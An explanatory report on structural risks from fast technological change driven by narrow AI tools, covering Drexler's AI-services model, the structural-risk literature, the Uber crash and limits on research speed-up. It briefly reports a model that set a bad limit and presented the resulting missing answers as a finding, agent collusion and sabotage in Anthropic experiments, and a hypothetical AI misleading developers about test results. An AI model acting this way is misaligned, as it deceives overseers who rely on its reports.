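# Rapid technological change without general AI as a source of structural risk

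## A world of fast technological change with only narrow AI tools

Rapid technological change without general AI is a scenario in the study of AI and its governance. In this scenario, AI systems greatly speed up science and engineering, but each remains a tool that people direct and can switch off. No machine escapes control, but the world could still become dangerous without anyone intending harm, because new drugs, weapons, materials and business methods could arrive faster than courts, regulators, markets and habits adjust to them. This danger would be structural, meaning that it would come from the way technology changes the incentives and surroundings of competent people who mean well.

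### Tools, general systems and human direction

A narrow tool is an AI system that performs a bounded kind of task for a person or organisation and pursues no open-ended goals of its own. Examples include programs that translate contracts or screen molecules for toxicity. A system could meet only one part of this definition. It might handle many kinds of task but pursue nothing beyond the task at hand, or it might trade in a single market but pursue profit there without limit.

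General AI means an AI system, or a single family of systems, that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Systems can fall anywhere between that and a narrow tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" much more broadly, for any system that can perform a variety of tasks. This includes AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, because users can adapt such models to several purposes. But AlphaFold 3 does one bounded kind of work and has no goals, so it counts as a narrow tool here. The same assessment defines an AI agent as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

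Automated science is the use of AI systems for research tasks that scientists used to do themselves, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments, analysing data or checking proofs. Research can be automated to different degrees. Narrow tools are enough, for example, for a laboratory to automate its data analysis while its director still chooses the questions.

Human direction means that people choose what each AI system does, can check its work and can stop it. It has three grades:

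- **Approving each action.** An engineer reads every command before the program runs it. The work can then go no faster than the engineer reads.
- **Setting the goals.** People state what they want and judge the result, and leave the steps to the system. This takes their attention at the start and the end.
- **Being able to stop the system.** People watch, and intervene if something looks wrong. This costs little on an ordinary day, but it protects nobody unless someone notices the trouble in time.

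In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) similarly divided research work into participation (acting inside the research process, and perhaps delaying it), guidance (setting objectives and assessing results) and monitoring (observing to prompt safety interventions). Participation is broader than approval because it includes doing some of the research. Otherwise the two lists match closely.

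### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest description of a world in which tools do the work, in a model he called comprehensive AI services. He proposed to look at how engineers produce AI systems and at what those systems do, which is to provide services such as translating a text, recognising an image or searching the internet. He was arguing against the typical picture in studies of superintelligence, in which a single rational agent with goals improves itself until it surpasses its makers.

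The argument starts with AI research, which advances through many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. None of these jobs requires universal competence. If advances in AI let people gradually automate and speed up any human task, then people can also automate the remaining human tasks in AI research, one at a time, and each automated task speeds up work on the rest. Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace of this feedback loop. The loop improves the common stock of techniques without any program having to rewrite itself. Stable, tested systems help to build the next stable systems, and a finished product such as a translation service contains none of the machinery used to develop it.

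The services become comprehensive because some of them develop new services. When a client wants something that no existing system provides, development services interpret the request, clarify it with the client, suggest an implementation, test it and monitor it in use. The collection can therefore cover a broad range of tasks even if each service is narrow.

Engineering design is one example of how narrow AI tools might work together. A conversational program turns a client's descriptions and sketches into a concept, and a second program turns the concept into a technical specification. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specification and repeats the process. Designs that pass screening and compare well with the alternatives may then be used. No component is designed to improve itself or to steer the world towards some preferred state. People stay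 involved throughout because design includes finding out what the client wants.

Agents are optional in this world. People will want some systems that plan and act, and developers can supply them as products with bounded tasks. Drexler thought that a self-directed general agent would add little practical value, since services could already do whatever a client might want from it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blog post about Drexler's report, illustrates this by contrasting evolution, which had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, with engineering, which produced the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

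The same reviewer had doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Training in simulated worlds might produce agents more readily than services. Thinking well may also require choosing what to look at next, which is already a small degree of agency. Slate Star Codex argued that if an agent does the job better, there will be pressure to build one. Drexler replies to the point about common sense that very broad reasoning can still be a service. This is a fair answer about what engineers could build but a weaker forecast of what they will build, so a world of tools might be a passing phase.

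Drexler's model also eventually goes beyond a world with only narrow tools. He wrote that the "comprehensive" in his phrase is in effect equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence. A complete set of services, with a seamless interface to coordinate them, would do nearly all cognitive work. The scenario fits the earlier stage of his model, when machines do much of the research and people still have to connect the pieces.

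### The risks that remain when the tools obey

Drexler saw many risks in this world, and the fourteenth section of his report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Two of the risks involve people losing control of AI. People could use the services to build dangerous general agents, and services that interact might together start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Another risk is deliberate misuse, since criminals and hostile states could use the same services as everyone else.

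The other two risks need neither. One is the spread of seductive and addictive applications. Developers already use AI to make games harder to stop playing and to tune messages for appeal without regard to truth, and Drexler expected enormous scope for systems that "please the people they harm". He called the other risk disruptive applications. He observed that every such application serves some practical purpose, yet "one person's service may be another person's threat". These applications may threaten a firm's way of making money, people's jobs, their privacy or a country's defences.

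Suppose a manufacturer asks a design service for a cheaper battery and gets one. Customers gain, but a rival's new factory loses most of its value, and the town around it loses its main employer. Or suppose a government commissions better radar purely for defence, and its neighbour can no longer be sure that its missiles would get through. In both cases the software did what its users asked, and neither user meant any harm, so an engineer cannot solve the problem by fixing the tool. Drexler noted that the disruptors and the disrupted may both have legitimate interests, so the remedies are political, legal and economic.

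He gave all this a single paragraph, without a worked example or an estimate of size. Elsewhere in the report, he argued that conventional risks such as failures, abuse and economic disruption are likely to arrive sooner than people expect, and perhaps in more acute forms, because automated research may make capabilities advance surprisingly fast. He deduced this from the model and offered no historical evidence that speed makes disruption worse, although much of the case for worrying about a world of obedient tools depends on such evidence.

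Alongside this list, Slate Star Codex discussed a concern raised by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. AI services may be better at pursuing measurable aims, such as clicks or profits, than vague ones, such as giving readers real value. If so, the tools would strengthen some purposes in society more than others, even if everyone had equal access to them and got exactly what they asked for.

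### The turbocharged economy

Drexler described how such a world might work but said less about what living through it would be like. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an article published by the research organisation Forethought in December 2025, briefly sketches this. In one of its three illustrative paths, the "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough abruptly produces extremely advanced agents. In another, "epistemics first", AI begins by changing how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

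The path closest to the scenario is the "turbocharged economy". AI systems take on increasingly ambitious tasks and drive growth in many sectors. Research speeds up in every field but still needs humans, and the world has to absorb many advanced technologies while social structures shift at unprecedented speed. Some people become enormously rich and large numbers lose their jobs. Governments may struggle to keep up with industry, and Forethought suggests contingency plans in case they fail. The path could end well, with a richer society that has learned by experiment how to deploy advanced technology. It could also leave a growing unemployed class and let small elites make key decisions, and powerful new technologies might trigger wars.

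Forethought argues that technological progress rarely jumps, so systems short of general AI should already be capable enough to change a good deal. Adoption can also be quick. Smartphones, navigation apps and automated translation each went from niche to widespread in less than a decade. These are reasons to take seriously the possibility of large changes before general AI, but they are not a forecast. Forethought gives no probabilities in the article and says it is more confident that the order of events matters than about what the order will be.

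The turbocharged economy also differs from the scenario because it includes autonomous agents of roughly human ability, which people learn to handle by trial and error, and because it leads to an intelligence explosion. The Foresight Institute has developed a purer version of the scenario, a "Tool AI" pathway with powerful but controllable systems.

### How far the premise holds in December 2026

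The premise holds only in part, because the leading models are broad. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, a single underlying model settled two open questions about black holes, designed three electronic devices that worked, and helped engineers with software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Drexler had expected differentiated systems for jobs as different as these. General-purpose models now do this work instead, even if customers mostly buy them for particular tasks.

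The models also work as agents, sometimes in large teams. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal, machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. No person could approve each action of a team that size. In smaller jobs, people still approve steps as the agent works, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section for these users.

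General AI in the full sense has not arrived, though the gap is narrowing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) sets the standard as matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. The model wrote six games for a tiny keyboard that had no public instructions. It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course as a website, but the first version was accurate and joyless, and the model did not notice that it was joyless. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on everyday work at their research organisation, Epoch AI. The best model met 65% of the standards an employee would have to meet. One model, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models being tested.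 In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. One organisation's tasks are a small sample of cognitive work, but a system that could do nearly all cognitive work ought to be able to do them to that standard.

People also still direct research, though mostly loosely. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported later figures from OpenAI, whose agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of one kind of complex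 coding task.

Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on swarms of its own agents, which is close to the risk Drexler saw in interacting services. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that present institutions are built on the assumption that oversight at human speed will suffice, and predicts that agents will take over some institutions entirely where they are faster or cheaper.

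The scenario is partly an idealisation, but it helps separate two dangers that occur together in practice. Suppose that a harmful pesticide, designed with AI, reaches the fields. The system may have misled its developers about the test results. Or it may have reported every result honestly, but the approvals office had 300 applications and only enough staff to handle 30. More trustworthy AI would prevent the first failure but not the second. If researchers assume that the tools obey, they can study the overloaded office without first settling whether machines will scheme.

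The separation is imperfect, because people in a hurry may stop approving each action, which gives the tools more autonomy. Problems found in a world of narrow tools also carry over to a world of autonomous agents better than safety does. An office that cannot cope with the output of obedient tools is unlikely to cope better when some of them misbehave, unless AI also helps the office. But even if a world of narrow tools proved perfectly safe, we could conclude little about the safety of a world with 1,000-agent teams.

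## What makes a risk structural

The idea of structural risk, whose best-known statement is in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), is meant for harms that arise partly from the conditions people work under. For example, when an overloaded approvals office lets through a harmful pesticide, an investigator will probably find somebody to blame, perhaps a chemist who missed a result or an official who signed a form too quickly. But a more careful official would still have had too many applications to review.

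### The last step in a causal chain

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, then both at the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, observed that people usually sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses a system unethically, for example to fake a politician's voice. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both descriptions tend to cover only the last step in a chain of causes, so policy concentrates on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and policy could also intervene at earlier steps.

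Sometimes no one is at fault and nothing malfunctions, even at the last step. Railways may have helped to bring about the First World War, for instance, although the trains ran as intended. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) describes a medical study whose reviewers hesitated to publish its finding that antibiotics relieved the symptoms of a certain disease. The finding was useful, but it could lead people to take more antibiotics, and so make bacteria more resistant, without anyone behaving unethically.

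Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their alternative a structural perspective because social scientists use "structure" for the environment and incentives people face, and "agency" for what individuals choose to do. To explain the difference, they proposed imagining a change in one agent's behaviour, such as a criminal's motives or an engineer's caution. If the danger is simply misuse or an accident, that change should reduce it significantly. In many situations, however, the risk would stay about the same. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

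The test concerns the level of risk, not whether a particular event would have happened. If a skier had stayed at home, there might have been no avalanche that morning, but the next skier would have faced the same slope. The "one agent" must also be acting within the existing rules. A parliament could prevent many harms by changing the law, so if parliaments counted, hardly any domestic risk would be structural.

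Technology and structure can affect each other. Technology can act on structure by putting pressure on sensible people to make risky choices, for example by making defence look like attack, letting a firm profit at the public's expense, or leading competitors to believe that the winner will take everything. Structure can act on technology when existing pressures affect how people build and use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

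### Three hard cases

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected her early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Hiring more and better engineers might have helped, but it would not have removed the pressure they worked under.

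The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its investigation nine months after that article, and its findings are more complicated. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) confirms that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, so the software was at fault after all. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and its replacement system relied on the human operator to act in an emergency. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make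 it less severe.

An alert operator would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life, so the crash looks like a plain accident when considered as a single event. The risk of such a crash, however, did not depend on this operator alone. The NTSB described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works, and Uber had no adequate safeguard against it. If this operator had been alert that night, the company would have gone on testing the same cars with other operators prone to the same lapse.

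The risk was largely structural for an operator or a junior engineer, but much less so for Uber, which could lower it on its own. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during automated driving, which by the NTSB's account reduced the risk. But Uber did not control other companies' tests. The NTSB's chairman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions". The NTSB addressed only one of its six recommendations to Uber, and the rest to federal and state authorities and the association of motor vehicle administrators.

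AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, where the stakes are higher, without malfunctioning. A state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to hit back. States protect this ability by hardening bunkers and hiding missiles and submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could undermine it by improving data collection and processing, which might let one state track, and perhaps destroy, forces that used to be safe. In a crisis, a state that feared losing its weapons would be under pressure to escalate first, even if its aims were purely defensive. A resulting war might not involve AI at all. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that deterrence could collapse even if one state only suspected that the other could track and destroy its forces.

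The risk is structural in the sense that much of the pressure would remain if a calmer leader took over in either country. That leader still could not be sure that the submarines were hidden or that the other side would hold back. But a state might reduce the danger on its own by making its submarines harder to find. The test is less conclusive for two or three players than for a crowd, because each player makes up a large part of the others' surroundings. The case is also hypothetical. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that "it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario really is".

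Fossil fuels come closest to a pure case of structural risk. People had burned them for thousands of years before their use spread in the nineteenth century. Kilian traces how that spread fed the growth of population and industry, and with it pollution, crowded cities, larger arms industries and a steady rise in carbon dioxide. The engines worked, and hardly anyone who used them wanted to warm the planet. If one driver or one power company had given up fossil fuels, the climate would be practically the same today. Each user gets the whole benefit of a journey or a warm house but bears only a tiny share of the damage, so a person who cuts back alone loses the benefit and prevents almost none of the harm to others.

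A tool that works perfectly could cause similar trouble much faster. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues imagine an AI platform that forecasts a 20% fall in maize yields, five years from now, in a region that grows 10% of the world's supply. The world would lose only 2% of its maize, but growers might start to hoard, prices might jump, and a strong country that expected to lose farmland might be tempted to seize some from a neighbour. Large exporters did ban maize exports during the 2008 food crisis. A single grower who refused to hoard would not stop the panic, nor would a more accurate forecast.

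### Overlap with accidents and misuse

Most real disasters have a mixture of causes. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) identify the same structural mechanisms before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. They argue that organisations building AI face the same dynamics however capable their systems become. Before such a disaster there is what safety engineers call a hazard, a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not done so yet (*Unsafe at any AUC*, 2026). It is often better to design a hazard out of the system than to keep guarding against it.

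Misuse can also have structural causes. Sam Clarke gives the example of researchers who release language models, or the techniques for training them, because their careers depend on publishing. Malicious actors then use these to mass-produce misinformation. Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's short guide, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), separates "AI risks with structural causes", such as the Uber crash, from "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", such as a nuclear war that starts because submarines are no longer safe. These two groups correspond to the two directions of influence.

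One of the non-AI risks Clarke and Whittlestone describe is close to the scenario of fast change with narrow tools. In it, AI makes it possible and profitable to develop risky fields such as biotechnology faster, and the resulting technologies reach people who use them to do great damage. The risk doesn't require malicious users, since a new product can also do damage through ordinary use.

### A category or a way of looking

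If accidents and misuse can also have structural causes, it is unclear whether "structural risk" is a kind of risk at all. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that it is mainly a way of looking at any risk, by asking how incentives lead even competent and well-meaning people towards harm. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can sensibly ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other remedies. They accept that talking about risks that arise mostly from structure can still be useful, as long as everyone remembers that the boundary is vague.

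The following year, the AI researcher David Krueger made the kind of claim they had warned against. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. He thought the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that somebody wanted a catastrophe, which almost nobody does. He expected somewhat selfish people to deploy AI negligently and recklessly, accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

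Several readers disagreed with Krueger about the terms. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", sounded as if no person or organisation had done anything wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that without the structural description, people would think developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. Another reader, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep a short way to distinguish a system that does what its designers intended from one that does not.

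Krueger also objected to the way Clarke and Whittlestone had described the Uber crash, since the engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would probably make the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed, and had come to think that the whole vocabulary was mostly an unnecessary abstraction. Things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often all of these at once. A separate comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's guide recommends a scale from the law:

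- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the harm was a known side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew that there was a chance of harm.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

The legal scale is clearer than "accident or misuse", but it measures how much one person is to blame, whereas the structural test concerns what would happen if that person behaved differently. The Uber engineers may have been reckless, but other engineers under the same pressure might have done the same. A driver today knows that petrol warms the planet, but the planet will keep warming even if that driver takes the bus. So calling a risk structural need not excuse anyone, which answers much of Shah's worry. Krueger's estimate is harder to defend, because "the large majority" has no clear meaning until he says how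 much of a risk must come from incentives before the whole risk counts as structural.

### Kilian's three classes

Kilian nevertheless tried to turn the perspective into a classification. He starts from Clarke's two groups and adds another:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing pressures that produce a hazard from AI. For example, a company that fears its competitors may release a model before it has tested it thoroughly.
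- **Antecedent AI system causes** begin with the technology, which then changes its surroundings. Kilian's examples include social media algorithms that push users towards extreme content, and the tracking of nuclear forces.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** are cycles in which each reaction provokes the next. China joined its civilian research to its military, which increased American distrust. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. This created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own.

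The feedback loops are a useful addition because they explain how a danger can keep growing without any new invention. However, the scheme is a loose way to sort risks. Kilian says that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the loops are not really a separate class, and he admits that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. He also counts the use of AI to design a bioweapon as an AI system cause, although it is a clear example of misuse. He concedes that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective".

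### Google DeepMind's definition and the question of time

The definition helps an AI company decide which dangers its own safety plan should cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) sets out such a plan for Google DeepMind. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes (the system does harm without knowing it) and structural risks. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent the harm. This extends the 2019 test from people to AI systems. The plan leaves structural risks out because they often call for new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to provide.

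Later in the same document, Shah and colleagues define structural risks differently, as harms that nobody intends and whose cause extends over so long that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". They add the condition about time to distinguish structural risks from mistakes, which happen so quickly that the society around the system stays roughly constant. Most of their examples of structural risk are slow. AI companions may distract people from real relationships, and machines may gradually take over political and economic responsibilities.

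The condition is a problem when technology changes quickly. Suppose that 100 firms use AI design tools to develop and sell new pesticides. Each product is safe by itself, but within 18 months the mixture kills most of the insects that pollinate a region's crops. Nobody intended this, every tool worked, and no single firm could have prevented it. The harm is not a mistake in DeepMind's sense, because it took many products and many months. If regulators need three years to test how the chemicals interact, 18 months is not plenty of time, so the definition, read literally, excludes this case.

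Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not exhaustive, so the gap is consistent with the rest of the plan. They cover part of the danger under mistakes, where they consider an AI system that discovers a harmful technology without identifying it as harmful. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. This covers only the discovery, and whether competing laboratories then rush to build such organisms depends on their incentives.

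A more generous reading is that the time condition applies to the cause and not to the harm, as when snow builds up for weeks before an avalanche. This works for many cases, but if AI speeds up research, the build-up becomes shorter too. Shah and colleagues themselves find it plausible that automated research will set off accelerating growth and leave people "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. What counts as plenty of time also depends on handling time, which is how long a society takes to notice a new problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Two years is plenty if that takes six months, but not if it takes five years. Anyone asking whether fast change is dangerous should therefore not assume that there will be enough time.

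### Existential risk without general AI

A structural risk can be fairly small, but *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued early on that AI short of general AI could contribute even to the worst outcomes. It uses two definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond, even if it wouldn't destroy that potential itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it might push countries to use or develop nuclear or biological weapons.

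The argument is that existing kinds of AI can create risks through their effects on power and information, even if no machine has goals of its own. Rivalry over AI between states could increase the chance of a nuclear war and take attention and money away from other dangers. Large technology companies can resist governments, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law. Recommendation systems that maximise users' engagement can also spread misinformation and make people more polarised. In a pandemic, people who distrust their institutions may refuse masks, quarantine and vaccines, and the same distrust makes it harder to agree on climate policy.

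Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer this as a hypothesis. They show plausible routes from narrow AI to catastrophe but do not estimate how much risk each one adds. They also deliberately say little about the benefits of AI, such as help in responding to a pandemic, so their argument does not establish whether narrow AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely on balance. Most of their routes involve surveillance, social media and rivalry between states, and they say little about faster invention. The closest they come is the possibility that AI could help malicious people design pathogens, which is misuse rather than structural risk. They give good reason to think that AI could affect existential risk without being general, but they leave open how the speed of technological change affects that risk.

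### The definition used from here on

The rest of this report still uses "structural risk" to mean danger from the way a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of competent, well-meaning people, but treats it as a matter of degree. A risk is more structural the less it would fall if any one person, firm or government behaved differently within the existing rules. Structural risks can include accidents and misuse, and some of the people involved may deserve blame. The definition sets no minimum duration, so both 18 months of pesticide use and two centuries of coal use can count.

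## Whether narrow tools could speed up technology that much

A society runs short of time to handle new technology only if that technology starts to arrive much faster than it used to. The best-known argument that this will happen assumes AI that can replace researchers. Narrow tools only assist researchers, so part of the argument does not apply to them.

### The growth of research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years. They estimate that human research effort, which depends on the number of researchers and their productivity, grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 18 years. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. In early 2025, companies' computing power for running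 models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of a given ability was falling to about a tenth each year. Together, these trends let companies run about 25 times as many equally capable systems each year. At that rate, AI research effort doubles every 11 weeks.

This growth makes little difference while AI contributes only a tiny part of all research. It becomes decisive once AI systems can together do almost all the cognitive work that research requires, because total research effort then grows nearly as fast as the AI part of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this point parity and think it is likely within two decades.

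Progress does not increase in proportion to research effort. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort, and people working on the same problem at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over those ten years. A rough check gives about 500-fold. At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century, and progress has needed that growth just to stay steady. Fitting the same progress into a tenth of the time would take roughly a further tenfold increase.

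Their conservative scenario exceeds this. In it, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after parity, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Laboratory work, equipment and slow experiments would hold research back, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the scenario still exceeds by a wide margin. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

The argument could survive large errors in the growth rates. It depends much more on whether AI effort can replace human effort. If AI can do nine-tenths of the work in a field and people have to do the rest, even ten million times as much AI effort would not speed up the human tenth. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this point about physical experiments, where they expect additional thinking to become less and less useful. They reply that AI could design much better experiments, extract more from old data,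 replace some experiments with simulations and eventually run laboratories with robots. With only narrow tools, however, people would also have to frame the questions, connect the tools and judge the results, so much more of the work would stay at human speed.

### How the slowest steps limit the whole

A short formula shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of research work that tools speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster they make it. Then:

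speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Take a project that needs 100 days of work. Tools do 70 days' worth 20 times faster, so that part now takes 3.5 days. The other 30 days stay as they were. The project takes 33.5 days and goes about three times faster, although most of the work in it goes 20 times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. The overall speed-up for other values is:

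| Share of work that tools speed up | Tools 5 times faster | Tools 20 times faster | Tools instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20.0 |

Once the tools are fairly fast, making them faster adds little. If they cover 70% of the work, going from 20 times faster to instant only raises the overall speed-up from 3.0 to 3.3 times. Most of the 25-fold annual growth in AI effort would go into making the tools faster in this way. Extending them to new kinds of work would help more, but extra computing power alone may not achieve that.

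AlphaFold is an extreme case of a narrow tool speeding up one task. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which by some measures would have taken experimenters millions of years of work. But if finding structures were 5% of the work of developing a drug, doing it instantly would speed up drug development by only about 5%.

Research as a whole could go ten times faster only if tools did at least 90% of the work, even if the tools worked instantly. If they were 20 times faster than people, they would have to do about 95% of it. Tools that did this much would be hard to tell apart from general AI. A century of progress in a decade therefore belongs mostly to scenarios with general AI, or something close to it.

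The formula holds the amount of work in a project fixed, but good tools can reduce it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two, and Co-Scientist, an AI agent that proposes and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are a very small sample. Still, a tool that picks better candidates can save laboratory time even if it cannot speed up any single experiment. Tools can also create work, because somebody has to check their output, and one invented claim deep in a long analysis may make the whole analysis worthless.

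Tripling research effort would not keep technology advancing at three times the old pace, because the easy discoveries would run out sooner. Suppose each year's worth of progress takes 4% more effort than the one before, roughly as the historical trend implies. If tools tripled research effort overnight and then stopped improving, while human effort kept growing as usual, the next ten years would bring about 23 years' worth of progress. A tenfold boost would bring only about 45 years' worth. Tools that kept improving would bring more, but the work they cannot do would still limit progress.

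### Why mathematics can speed up more than medicine

The slow share of the work differs greatly between fields. If a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step without laboratory work or patients. Programmers can test much of their code this way too. This is why a large team of AI agents could produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians still have to understand the results. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a proof-writing system, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

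In the laboratory sciences, AI has made it much faster to come up with ideas, but testing them is still slow. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to the AI agent Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days, with the team's own at the top. Google DeepMind reports that having this at the start would have saved the team years. They would still have had to grow the bacteria and do the experiments to find out which explanation was true.

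Drug trials are slower still. A trial that has to follow patients for two years takes two years, however quickly software analyses the results. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and trials and official review take six of them. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. Companies could test more drugs at once, but they would need more patients, staff and money. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and cells grow no faster in them.

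MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest fields do not limit the average. Even if medicine stood still, large enough advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas like computational biology could amount to a century's worth of progress. This is a fair point about averages, but a century's worth of theorems and software would change the world in different ways from a century's worth of vaccines, engines and crops. Structural risk also doesn't depend only on the average, because a single field that suddenly goes five times faster can overwhelm its regulators even if technology as a whole has barely sped up.

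### What researchers gained from AI in 2026

So far, the measured gains are modest. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, this means doing the same work in about 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research.

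About 41% of these scientists also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. We would expect this if AI sped up the early steps of research but not the experiments. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery. A longer list of hypotheses is not a loss if scientists can pick better ones from it.

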